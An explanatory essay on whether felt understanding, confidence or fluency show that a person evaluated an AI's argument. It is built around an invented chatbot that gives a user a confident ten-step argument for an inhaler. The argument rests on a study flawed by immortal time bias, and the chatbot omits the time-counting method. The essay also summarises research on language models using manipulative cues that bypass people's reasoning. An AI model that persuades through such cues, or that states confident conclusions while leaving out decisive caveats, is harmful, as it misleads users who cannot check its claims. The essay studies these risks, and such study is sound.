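# Can felt understanding or confidence show that a person evaluated an AI's argument?

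## What does it mean to have evaluated an argument?

Evaluating an argument means assessing whether its reasons support its conclusion. People who change their minds after reading an argument usually believe they did this. When asked, they say that they understood the argument, that they are sure of the conclusion, or that the argument was easy to follow. Psychologists call such answers self-reports. Whether self-reports are good evidence of evaluation now matters in practice, because AI systems write arguments on medicine, law and science for people who cannot check them. If reports of understanding were good evidence, asking for them would be an easy way to tell whether an AI system had persuaded someone with reasons or by some other means. Work on this question comes from the psychology of understanding and confidence, the statistics of forecasting and the philosophy of manipulation.

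Health advice is an everyday case. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that in June 2026, 34% of US adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 22% said they did so for information about treatments. By their own report, 95% of these health users found the information at least somewhat helpful.

### A ten-step argument about an inhaler

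Take an invented user, Ruth. Her father has just come home from hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that narrows the airways, largely for good. She asks a chatbot whether an inhaled corticosteroid, an anti-inflammatory drug, would help him live longer. It replies:

1. COPD narrows the airways.
2. The airways of people with COPD are also inflamed.
3. Inhaled corticosteroids reduce inflammation.
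4. They work very well in asthma, where inflammation matters too.
5. So they might help in COPD.
6. Researchers in Ontario followed 22,620 patients over 65 for up to a year after a hospital stay for COPD, and about half filled a prescription for the drug within 90 days.
7. Those who filled one died at 0.71 times the rate of those who did not, so the drug cuts deaths by 29%.
8. Ruth's father is over 65 and has just left hospital, like the patients in the study.
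9. He has no condition that rules the drug out.
10. So the drug would probably help him live longer.

Before reading the AI's argument, Ruth put the chance that the drug would prolong her father's life at 40%. Now she puts it at 80%. She tells her brother, "I followed it."

The chatbot is invented, but the mistake in step seven comes from a real study by Sin and Tu, two Ontario researchers. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, traced it to how they sorted their patients. Patients counted as users of the drug if they filled a prescription in the first 90 days, so they had to survive until they filled it. A patient who died on day 20 without filling one went into the non-user group. The researchers also counted users' days before the first prescription as days on the drug, though by definition no user could die during that time. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time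 bias.

Suissa shows the size of the error with rounded numbers. In the example, each group has 12,000 patients and 9,000 person-years of follow-up (one person-year is one patient followed for one year), with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users. The death rates are 11.1 and 15.6 per 100 person-years, a ratio of 0.71. But if users waited 45 days on average for their first prescription, about 1,500 of their person-years should be counted as non-user time. The rates then become 1,000/7,500 and 1,400/10,500, which both equal 13.3 per 100 person-years, so the apparent benefit disappears. Similarly, an analysis of a later randomised trial of 6,112 patients, which separated the effect of the corticosteroid from that of the drug often combined with it, found a death-rate ratio of 1.00 for the corticosteroid.

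Ruth could not have found this, because she has no training in epidemiology and the chatbot's summary leaves out how the researchers counted time. This is an uncheckable argument for her, meaning that she cannot verify at least one decisive step with the knowledge, time and tools she has. An epidemiologist with the original paper might be able to check the same ten steps, although expertise is no guarantee. Suissa describes a second team that published a COPD study and claimed in its title that the designs were free of immortal time bias. The study's non-user group included only the 538 patients who did not receive the drug at any point in the year and left out 2,769 who started it later, which reintroduced the bias.

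### Evaluation and bypassing

Evaluating an argument means assessing whether its reasons support its conclusion, so that a worse argument would move you less. Suppose that in step seven the chatbot had instead cited a sound trial, which assigned the drug at random and found that treated patients died less often. If that version would have moved Ruth from 40% to 80%, just as the flawed one did, then she didn't evaluate step seven, because its quality made no difference to her.

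Both halves of that definition are needed. A worse argument might persuade Ruth less only because it was longer and bored her, not because she assessed its reasons. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask what it takes to hold a belief *for* a reason. They call this link between a belief and a reason the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man is so rattled by seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief, but it is not his reason for it.

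The counterfactual half of the definition also has a weakness. A belief can have several supports, each sufficient alone, so it can survive the loss of any one of them. A statistician might check a sound version of step seven correctly but trust the chatbot so completely that she would have accepted a flawed version despite her own objections. She assessed the reasons, but because a worse argument would have persuaded her just as much, she does not count as having evaluated the argument under the definition used here. This is a drawback of the definition, though perhaps an acceptable one when the question is what changed her mind.

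Bypassing, in contrast to evaluation, means changing a belief in a way that does not depend on the person's assessment of reasons. An argument's confident tone, its length, or the person's wish that its conclusion were true could change a belief this way.

Many philosophers who write about manipulation think this difference also matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Claudia Mills, who describes a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it gets the result. Thomas Hill takes Kant's duty of respect to include the idea that we should reason with other people rather than use nonrational techniques on them. Both views reflect the thought that if an argument persuades Ruth only if it is good, her own judgement determines whether she accepts the speaker's conclusion.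 If it persuades her whatever its quality, the speaker could have used the same means to persuade her of the opposite, and her ability to reason would not have protected her.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, from manipulation, which circumvents or degrades the capacity to reason. Its studies, with 10,101 participants, measured how often a model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The paper calls the second measure *persuasive* efficacy because either kind of influence can change beliefs. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict efficacy. A tester can therefore know what the model did and how much the person changed without knowing whether rational persuasion or manipulation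 caused the change.

Bypassing is different from manipulation. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines someone who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months and prepares the friend to believe it by offering only sound arguments and sensible advice until then. The friend may evaluate every one of those arguments and still be manipulated. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept testimony without conscious deliberation, and that nobody would normally call this manipulation. Evaluation and bypassing describe what happened in the listener, so saying that Ruth's belief bypassed her assessment of step seven does not accuse the chatbot of anything.

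### Checking nine steps, or only the source

Evaluation comes in degrees. Ruth may have thought hard about nine of the ten steps and taken step seven on trust. She may know from asthma in the family that inhaled steroids calm inflammation, and from the hospital that nothing rules the drug out for her father. Or she may instead have skimmed all ten steps and believed the conclusion because the chatbot had been right before. The two cases differ in what would have made her change her belief less.

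| What Ruth assessed | Would an error in step three have mattered? | Would the error in step seven have mattered? | Would a less reliable source have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps | Yes | Yes | A little, for the facts cited |
| Nine steps, with step seven on trust | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only the source | No | No | Yes |
| Neither the steps nor the source | No | No | No |

Scoring the second row as 90% evaluation would be a mistake. The 29% figure in step seven is the argument's only evidence that the drug prolongs anyone's life. The other steps make that claim plausible or apply it to one man. Without step seven, a reader who had checked the rest perfectly could conclude only that the drug might help.

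Someone who assesses only the source is evaluating a different argument, namely that this source is reliable and gives this conclusion, so the conclusion is probably right. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* explains that laypeople who cannot judge "what is true" can instead ask "whom to believe". They can look for signs of expertise, integrity and goodwill in a human expert, but it is less clear what Ruth should look for in a chatbot.

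Such trust can be reasonable. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something just by having good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Anyone who insisted on checking everything personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. But Hardwig required the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. Ruth's chain runs through the chatbot to researchers who did the inquiry and published a wrong conclusion. Her trust may therefore have been reasonable while her belief was unsupported.

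Hardwig also saw that someone who says "I followed it" may still be unable to judge the argument. A layperson may not understand an expert's reasons, or may understand them without being able to appreciate why they are good. For instance, Hardwig could read a study of how mass media affect voters without being competent to assess its merits.

### What "I followed it" could show

Ruth's remark could refer to any of three self-reports that researchers collect separately. The first is felt understanding, the sense of having grasped something, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating on a scale, say from 1 to 7. The second is confidence, the probability or rating a person gives to their own answer being right, such as Ruth's 80%. The third is processing ease, or fluency, which is how effortless it feels to read, follow or recall something. These reports can differ. For example,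 a person may find a text easy to read but still feel unsure about it.

Each of them might be taken as evidence for four different claims.

- Ruth understood the words. She knows what "died at 0.71 times the rate" means and could repeat the step to her brother.
- Ruth grasped the support relation. She sees why the reasons make the conclusion more likely, and would see it if they did not.
- The conclusion is true.
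- Her belief changed through evaluation.

Someone can understand every word of step seven without grasping whether it supports the conclusion. People also tend to rate their understanding of how something works higher before they try to explain it than afterwards, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A conclusion can also be true even if the argument for it doesn't support it. Suppose the father's inhaler also contained a long-acting beta-agonist, a drug that relaxes the airways. In the later analysis of the randomised trial, that component was associated with 17% fewer deaths. "This inhaler would probably help him live longer" might then be true, but step seven would still be no reason to believe it.

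The difference between grasping an argument and changing one's mind because of it is harder to see, but a well-known thought experiment by Keith Lehrer illustrates it. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer, who is superstitious, reads the cards and comes to believe that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows this, and he recognises that it does. But the crimes are so horrible, and he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims caught, that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him, and only the cards could. Philosophers disagree about whether the lawyer *knows* that his client is innocent. Lehrer thought the reasoning could give him knowledge, and Alvin Goldman was unconvinced. Either way, the lawyer could truthfully report that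 he understood the argument, saw why it worked and was certain of the conclusion, even though the argument did not change his mind.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

Of the three self-reports, confidence is the easiest to check, because a researcher with an answer key can compare it with the facts. This comparison bears directly on whether a person's conclusions are true, but it may not show how the person reached them.

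Researchers assess confidence by its calibration and its discrimination. As an invented example, suppose Ruth reads ten AI arguments on ten medical questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, she picks an answer and states how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that level, so about 80% of the answers she gives at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones.

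| Judgement | Stated confidence | Answer | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | Right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | Right | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.6 | Wrong | 0.36 |

The last column gives the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome. In the notation of *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), with $x_i$ for the stated probability and $y_i$ for the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong),

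$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

The squared gaps add up to 3.05, so Ruth scores 0.305. Lower is better, and Ruth would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25 because each gap is then 0.5.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. One sorts the judgements into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence $p_k$ and accuracy $q_k$ in each bin, and averages the gaps, with weights $w_k$ for the share of judgements in each bin:

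$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} w_k\,|p_k-q_k|$$

When Ruth's confidence was 0.9, she was right three times in five, a gap of 0.3. When it was 0.6, she was right twice in five, a gap of 0.2. Each confidence level accounts for half her judgements, so her expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the two gaps, 0.25.

One measure of discrimination is the difference between Ruth's average confidence when she was right (0.78) and when she was wrong (0.72), which is small. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Ruth's five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so her AUC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. Guessing would give 0.50 and perfect separation would give 1.

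The Brier score mixes the two qualities, and a little algebra separates them. Within a bin, the average squared gap is $q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2$, which rearranges to $(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$. Averaging this over the bins, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) splits the score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is the weighted average of $(p_k-q_k)^2$, and Ruth's penalty for it is 0.065. Resolution is the weighted average of $(q_k-\bar y)^2$, where $\bar y$ is her overall accuracy. It is a credit for sorting answers into bins that differ in accuracy, and hers is only 0.01. Uncertainty is $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, which depends only on how often she was right. She was right half the time, so it is 0.25. Her total score is 0.065 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.305, as before.

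A good score for calibration can hide a bad score for discrimination, and vice versa. Someone who gave Ruth's ten answers and said 50% each time would have an ECE of zero but no discrimination. Someone who said 100% for the five right answers and 90% for the five wrong ones would have a perfect AUC of 1, but an ECE of 0.45 and a Brier score of 0.405, which is worse than Ruth's. Ten judgements are also far too few for a real study. If one of the wrong answers Ruth gave with 90% confidence had been right, her ECE would have fallen from 0.25 to 0.15.

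## How far does felt understanding outrun real understanding?

Researchers can score confidence by checking it against the correct answers, but they can't score felt understanding this way because nobody knows how well someone must understand a zipper to merit a 5 out of 7. Psychologists therefore usually ask people to rate their understanding of something, explain it, and then rate their understanding again. Rozenblit and Keil introduced this method in 2002, in their work on the illusion of explanatory depth.

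### Rating, explaining and rating again

According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants the rating scale by showing them what low (1), middling (4) and high (7) understanding of a crossbow would look like. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as can openers and zippers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that they then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, linking the steps in a causal chain.

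Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, followed nearly the same procedure. Their participants rated their understanding of each device five times:

1. before explaining anything;
2. after writing the explanation;
3. after trying to answer a diagnostic question about the mechanism (for a manual air pump, how pulling the handle causes air to enter the chamber);
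4. after reading a short expert explanation, when they rated how well they had understood the device *before* reading it;
5. once more, for how well they understood it now.

The first four ratings concern what the person already knew. If they fall, the person has changed their mind about their own knowledge. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz used the third rating as the best estimate of what people thought they knew after testing that knowledge.

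Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of devices lower after explaining them than before. Someone might rate their understanding of zippers a 5, write that the slider pushes the teeth together, and then notice that they don't know why the teeth stay together. Later researchers found the same drop in children and in adults with expert knowledge.

Rozenblit and Keil tested whether the drop occurs because people are overconfident about everything, or because any writing task makes them more modest. They repeated the experiment with facts, such as the capitals of countries, procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and stories, such as the plots of films. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, the drop was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories.

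A plausible reason for the contrast is that people who try to recall a capital find out at once whether a name comes to mind. Explanations have layers, and it is harder to tell whether one has understood them all. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people who understand a phenomenon at one level, such as what they can observe, wrongly assume that they also understand the underlying mechanism.

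### What the first rating is about

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that people were answering different questions in the first rating and the later ones. Rozenblit and Keil had asked people how well they understood each device, and a person could reasonably take this to mean how well they knew what the device does. After writing a causal explanation, the same person would judge how well they knew the device's parts and their interactions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help them.

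To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave 83 students one of two versions of the first question. Some rated their general understanding of 15 devices, as in the original study, and others rated how well they understood the devices' physical and mechanical workings. All of them then explained a zipper and a manual air pump. With the more specific question, the drop disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. Across both devices, the more specific wording reduced the drop by about 0.6 standard deviations. That is a large effect for a change in wording, but an experiment with two devices can't show how general it is.

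They also tried to improve the explanations. Before writing, some students listed things similar to the device and said how each differed from it, which should have drawn attention to how the device's parts relate. Their explanations remained shallow, and the drop got larger, mainly for the zipper.

If Silk-Eglit and Kurtz are right, the illusion is partly a misunderstanding between the researcher and the participant. But this doesn't make the first rating any more useful as evidence. When Ruth says that she followed the chatbot's argument, she may mean that she knows what it claims. In that case, she hadn't considered whether she saw how the death rates bear on the conclusion, and a researcher would be wrong to treat her answer as evidence that she did.

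Another explanation is that people fail to separate what they know from what others know. Wilson describes a study by Sloman and Rabb (2016) that used made-up phenomena. People rated their own understanding higher when the researchers told them that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the information was easily accessible. Because the phenomena were made up, the higher ratings can't have come from understanding them better.

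### Justifying a position

Devices are very different from arguments. In the study most relevant to arguments, *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, Fisher and Keil asked whether people also overrate how well they can justify their opinions.

Fisher and Keil trained 118 people online to rate the quality of arguments. They kept the 95 whose ratings of sample arguments were close to the average, to exclude anyone who couldn't use the scale. These participants considered 20 controversial topics, such as capital punishment and the existence of God, and rated from 1 to 7 how well they could justify their own position on each. They took an average of 115 seconds for all 20, or under six seconds a topic, too little time to rehearse an argument. They then wrote the best argument they could on four of the topics and rated themselves again, and their average rating fell from 4.40 to 3.72.

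Fisher and Keil then varied the task, with new participants each time:

| What people rated | Before writing | After writing | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justifying their own position | 4.40 | 3.72 | 0.68 |
| The same, as other online participants would rate it | 4.08 | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Listing pros and cons | 3.78 | 2.86 | 0.92 |
| Justifying the opposing position | 3.78 | 3.06 | 0.72 |
| Justifying their own position, after first arguing the opposite | 4.20 | 3.47 | 0.73 |

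The ratings fell every time, even when participants first wrote about an occasion when intuition had misled them, an exercise meant to make them more reflective. Because nothing removed the drop, a sceptic might say that people always feel less able after a task than before it. Fisher and Keil reply that Rozenblit and Keil often found no drop for facts, procedures and stories. This is a fair answer, but it relies on comparison with a different study.

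A drop in ratings is the difference between two self-reports, and the second may be wrong too. Fisher and Keil therefore had 27 new participants judge 36 of the written arguments, with at least seven judges for each. The judges gave an average of 3.31. The writers had given their own arguments 4.03, even after writing had lowered their ratings. If the judges were right, people overrate themselves by more than the drop shows.

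However, the judges were not experts, and some presumably disagreed with the positions they were reading, which could have lowered their scores. The second row of the table gives weak evidence of this. When Fisher and Keil asked people to predict how other online participants would rate their arguments, the average prediction after writing was 3.35, almost the same as the judges' average. But these were different people and different arguments, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those in the first study.

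The most important result for self-reports is that people who cared more about the topics rated themselves higher, both before writing (a correlation of 0.45) and afterwards (0.38), but judges did not find their arguments significantly better (0.12). Caring seems to have raised people's opinion of their arguments without improving the arguments, though with only 36 arguments, the true correlation with quality could be as high as about 0.4. When people first argued the opposite side, caring no longer correlated with the initial rating, but they still overrated themselves on average.

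If everyone rated their understanding one point too high, a researcher could subtract a point and still learn who understood more. Self-reports are less useful if ratings also rise with how much people care, because a difference between two people's ratings may then only show that one of them cares more. Ruth cares a great deal about her father's inhaler, so a high rating from her may reflect that concern rather than her understanding.

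### Explaining a policy

If people hold strong opinions because they think they understand an issue, showing them that they don't should moderate their opinions. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested this with policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, then explained in detail how two of them worked. After explaining, they rated their understanding lower, with the average falling from 3.82 to 3.45.

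Fernbach and colleagues measured how extreme a position was by its distance from the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so "strongly against" and "strongly in favour" both scored 3. Among the 87 participants who gave their position before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them might have felt obliged to tone down their position after a poor explanation, so a second group gave their position only afterwards. They averaged 1.19, also significantly lower than the first group's initial 1.41.

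In a second experiment, some participants explained how a policy worked and others listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Those who listed reasons lowered their ratings of their own understanding less than those who explained the policy. The small drop among those asked for reasons came from people who couldn't give any. People can base their reasons on values or feelings, so they can list several without discovering that they don't know how the policy would work.

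This seems to conflict with Fisher and Keil, whose participants lowered their ratings after writing this sort of justification. Fisher and Keil suggest that the topics explain the difference, since theirs were familiar ones like abortion, for which there is no mechanism to describe. The questions may also explain it. Fisher and Keil asked people how well they could justify a position and then had them justify it. In the other study, the people who listed reasons had rated how well they understood a policy, and listing reasons didn't test that. On either account, people seem to revise a rating when they try to do what they rated themselves on.

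Later studies have not reproduced the effect on people's positions. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the study, by Crawford and Ruscio (2021) and by Walker and colleagues (2023), and marks both as failures. Crawford and Ruscio repeated the study's second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 participants, compared with 112 in the original analysis. People again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate.

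The drop in felt understanding replicated, but the change in opinion didn't. If people's opinions on these policies had depended on their sense of understanding, lowering that sense should have shifted the opinions at least a little, and apparently it didn't. The participants had held many of these opinions for years, and a belief formed five minutes ago might be easier to change. Still, it would be risky to assume that a person believes an argument's conclusion because they feel they understand the argument, even when the feeling and the belief arise at the same time.

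### Do people find a specific gap?

Meyers and colleagues (2023) had people explain one item and then re-rate their understanding of six, including five they had not explained. Ratings fell for the unexplained items too, even when these came from a different domain. Explaining one thing can't reveal gaps in someone's knowledge of something unrelated, so this result casts doubt on the usual account, which is that ratings fall because people who try to explain a zipper discover what they don't know about zippers.

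Suppose that explaining how zippers work lowers a person's rating of their understanding of zippers by 1 point and of can openers by 0.7. Then only 0.3 points of the drop for zippers requires anything specific to zippers. The rest could come from the person sensibly inferring that if they were wrong about zippers, they are probably wrong about can openers too. Or they may have learned only that the researchers expect more detail than they had assumed, and so started using the scale more strictly without changing their view of how much they understand.

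Wilson criticises Meyers and colleagues for collecting all the second ratings on one page, which invites people to compare the items. Rozenblit and Keil had asked for each new rating straight after the relevant explanation. Meyers and colleagues also tested the explained and unexplained items separately and warned readers against comparing the two drops. Wilson therefore had people explain six devices and re-rate twelve. Ratings fell for both sets of devices, but more for the six unexplained ones. An earlier dissertation by Roeder (2016) had found a smaller drop for unexplained items. Together, the three studies make it fairly clear that ratings also drop for unexplained items, but not how much of the drop, if any, is specific to the item explained.

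Some evidence does favour the usual account. In two of Meyers and colleagues' experiments, a control group that copied out a ready-made explanation lowered its ratings less than people who wrote their own. Johnson and colleagues (2016) found the same for people who only reflected on whether they could explain something. Wilson and Marsh (2023) found that the number of causal links in a person's explanation predicted how far their rating fell. So trying to explain seems to have its own effect, though people may draw a broad lesson from it.

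Wilson also considers regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when measured again. This could explain why a person's rating falls from 7 to 5. But it should also raise some of the 1s and 2s, so by itself it wouldn't lower a group's average unless the researchers had chosen items that people initially rated unusually high. Fisher and Keil assigned the topics at random. In Wilson's second experiment, people who returned a week later still gave somewhat lower ratings, even for devices they had not seen before, and explaining lowered these ratings again.

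All this weakens the claim that explaining works by revealing specific gaps in understanding. A lower rating shows that the person has become more modest, but not necessarily that they found a flaw in their understanding of the item. When explaining is used to test whether someone evaluated an argument, their explanation is better evidence than the change in their rating.

### An argument someone has just read

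The people in these experiments rated their knowledge of things that had been around them for years and that many of them had never tried to explain. Ruth, by contrast, rated her understanding of an argument she had just read, which set out its own steps. She might know its contents much better than most people know the inside of a lock, so we can't use the size of the drop for locks, policies or opinions on capital punishment to estimate how much she overrates herself.

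Research on learning is closer to the case of an AI's argument, because learners also judge how well they understood something that another person has just explained. In studies of text comprehension, people read a text, judge how well they understood it and then take a test. The paper on physics videos, which cites work in this field by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, describes overestimating one's learning as the norm. It also suggests that people are especially prone to this when someone explains something to them, as in an online video.

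A reader can overestimate her understanding and still judge correctly which texts she understands better. Suppose she rates her understanding of three texts 7, 6 and 5, then answers 60%, 50% and 40% of the questions on them correctly. She has overrated herself, which is a failure of calibration, but she has ranked the texts correctly, which is discrimination. The drop in the classic experiments is mostly evidence about calibration. To learn whether higher ratings go with better understanding, researchers have to compare ratings with test results text by text.

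There is some evidence that people judge arguments partly on things other than quality. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, people rated how well justified fallacious arguments were on five topics, including cannabis, euthanasia and nuclear power. In nine of ten sets of fallacies, their attitude to the topic predicted these ratings better than measures of their thinking ability did. They found it harder to see that an argument was poor when it supported their own side. Ruth might have the same difficulty, because she wants the drug to work. People in the study rated the arguments rather than their own understanding, but the results are consistent with Fisher and Keil's finding about caring.

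The finding about made-up phenomena probably applies to chatbots too, since it didn't depend on prior familiarity with the subject. If hearing that scientists understand something can raise people's sense of understanding it, a chatbot that appears to know the answer might do the same. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion could grow when people mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one. This is a conjecture, and experiments with chatbot explanations are a better guide to the size of any such effect.

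The best-supported conclusion is that people can sincerely report that they understand something and then fail to explain or justify it to their own satisfaction. When people explained devices or policies, or justified their own opinions, they rated themselves lower afterwards on average. Someone who has just read an argument could make the same mistake, so a rating of 6 from Ruth is weak evidence that she could say why each step supports the next.

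Explaining the argument might not correct her mistake. An argument resembles a story in that its steps can be retold in order, and retelling stories lowered people's ratings very little. Suppose Ruth tries to explain step seven. She writes that about half the patients filled a prescription, that those who did died at 0.71 times the rate of the others, and that the drug must therefore have prevented some deaths. She has repeated everything the chatbot told her, so she would notice no gap. People who explain a zipper badly can notice what is missing, but the fault in step seven lies in how the researchers counted time, which the chatbot never mentioned. A diagnostic question like the one about the air pump might expose the fault, such as which group a patient belonged to if he died on day 20 without filling a prescription, but only someone who already suspected the error would think to ask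 it.

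## Why can an argument feel clear and convincing when it has not been checked?

Ruth noticed no gap in the chatbot's argument and found it easy to follow. Psychologists study this ease, or fluency, by making a message easier to take in without changing its content. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list several ways to do this, such as strong contrast between text and background, readable handwriting and fonts, clear sound, and a speaker with a familiar accent. Some of these make people believe the message more, though none is a reason to believe it.

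### Repeated and legible statements

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe an experiment by Hasher and colleagues (1977). People heard 40 statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a second session they heard 40 statements, 20 of them repeats, and rated the repeats as more likely to be true than the new ones.

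Begg and colleagues (1992) found that hearing a statement before can make people more likely to believe it, even when remembering its source should make them doubt it. They told people that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice was false, or the reverse. Later, people were more likely to accept statements from the "false" voice than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten who said them, but the statements still came easily to mind. People may sometimes believe a repeated claim because they think a second source has confirmed it, but that doesn't fully explain this result.

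To separate ease of reading from repetition, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed people each statement only once. On a computer screen, 229 students saw 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged whether each statement was true, and they said "true" more often when the colour was easy to read. The colour of the letters is no evidence about where Osorno is, so this is a clear case of bypassing.

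The effect of legibility is also small. In Reber and Schwarz's study, the colour of the text made a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, whereas a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) put the effect of repetition at 0.49. The students also had little else to judge by, since few people know where Osorno is. A reader of a ten-step argument has much more to consider, and legible type alone probably wouldn't raise her confidence from 40% to 80%.

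Wording can have a similar effect. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people thought "Birds of a feather flock together" was truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Ease also seems to have more influence when it is unexpected. Hansen and colleagues (2008) found an especially strong effect when an easy statement followed a run of moderately easy ones. If the same is true of explanations, a chatbot's account of a drug trial might be unusually persuasive to someone who expected not to understand it.

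### Easy texts, brain scans and solved anagrams

Scharrer and colleagues studied laypeople who read scientific claims together with the evidence for them, which is closer to Ruth's situation than reading statements about cities without reasons. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), laypeople agreed more with the claims, and were more confident in their own judgement of them, after reading articles written for the public than after reading articles written for experts. *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012) reported earlier experiments in which people who had read easier texts also felt less need to consult an expert. Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect.

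Some of that extra confidence may be deserved, because people understand more of a text they can read. But a popular article usually leaves out much of the method, which an expert would need to judge the claim. Simplifying an article can therefore make readers more willing to judge it while removing information they need to judge it well. The chatbot did this to Ruth when it left out how the researchers counted time.

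Ease can't be the only reason, because people also like some explanations better when they contain difficult material. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that they have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions of each explanation also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the reasoning.

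People without training in neuroscience, and students taking a course in it, found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience, but experts did not. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect and found that pictures of brains did not strengthen it. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found a similar preference in other sciences, for example when an explanation in biology included irrelevant chemistry. They think people like explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, whether or not those details explain anything.

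The untrained participants did assess the reasons to some extent, since they preferred good explanations to bad ones. The neuroscience mainly narrowed the difference. So a person can partly evaluate an argument and partly respond to something irrelevant in it, and can feel satisfied because of both at once.

A sudden feeling of insight about one thing can also make something else seem true. Laukkonen and colleagues (2020), in *The Dark Side of Eureka*, showed 300 people factual claims in which one word was scrambled. Solving the anagram gave no evidence about whether the claim was true, but people rated claims as truer when they had solved it, especially when they reported an "aha" moment. This happened even with false claims.

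One weakness of this experiment is that the researchers couldn't control who solved the scrambled word or felt an "aha". Perhaps people solve an anagram more easily when they already find the claim plausible. In a follow-up with statements about worldviews, the same group found the effect only when the "aha" and the statement came together, which makes it more likely that the feeling itself was responsible. Readers of an argument often feel an "aha" just as they meet a claim. Ruth may have felt a small click when she read that steroids work in asthma, and that feeling could have made whatever came next a little more convincing.

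A person can feel that they understand an explanation, and be right, even when the explanation is false. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* (2023) concerns videos that present common misconceptions as correct physics. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer summarise the result in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), writing that such explanations can leave learners with a strong sense of having understood. They point out that these learners may have understood the explanation perfectly well, even though it was false. Common misconceptions are presumably easy to accept because they agree with what people already think.

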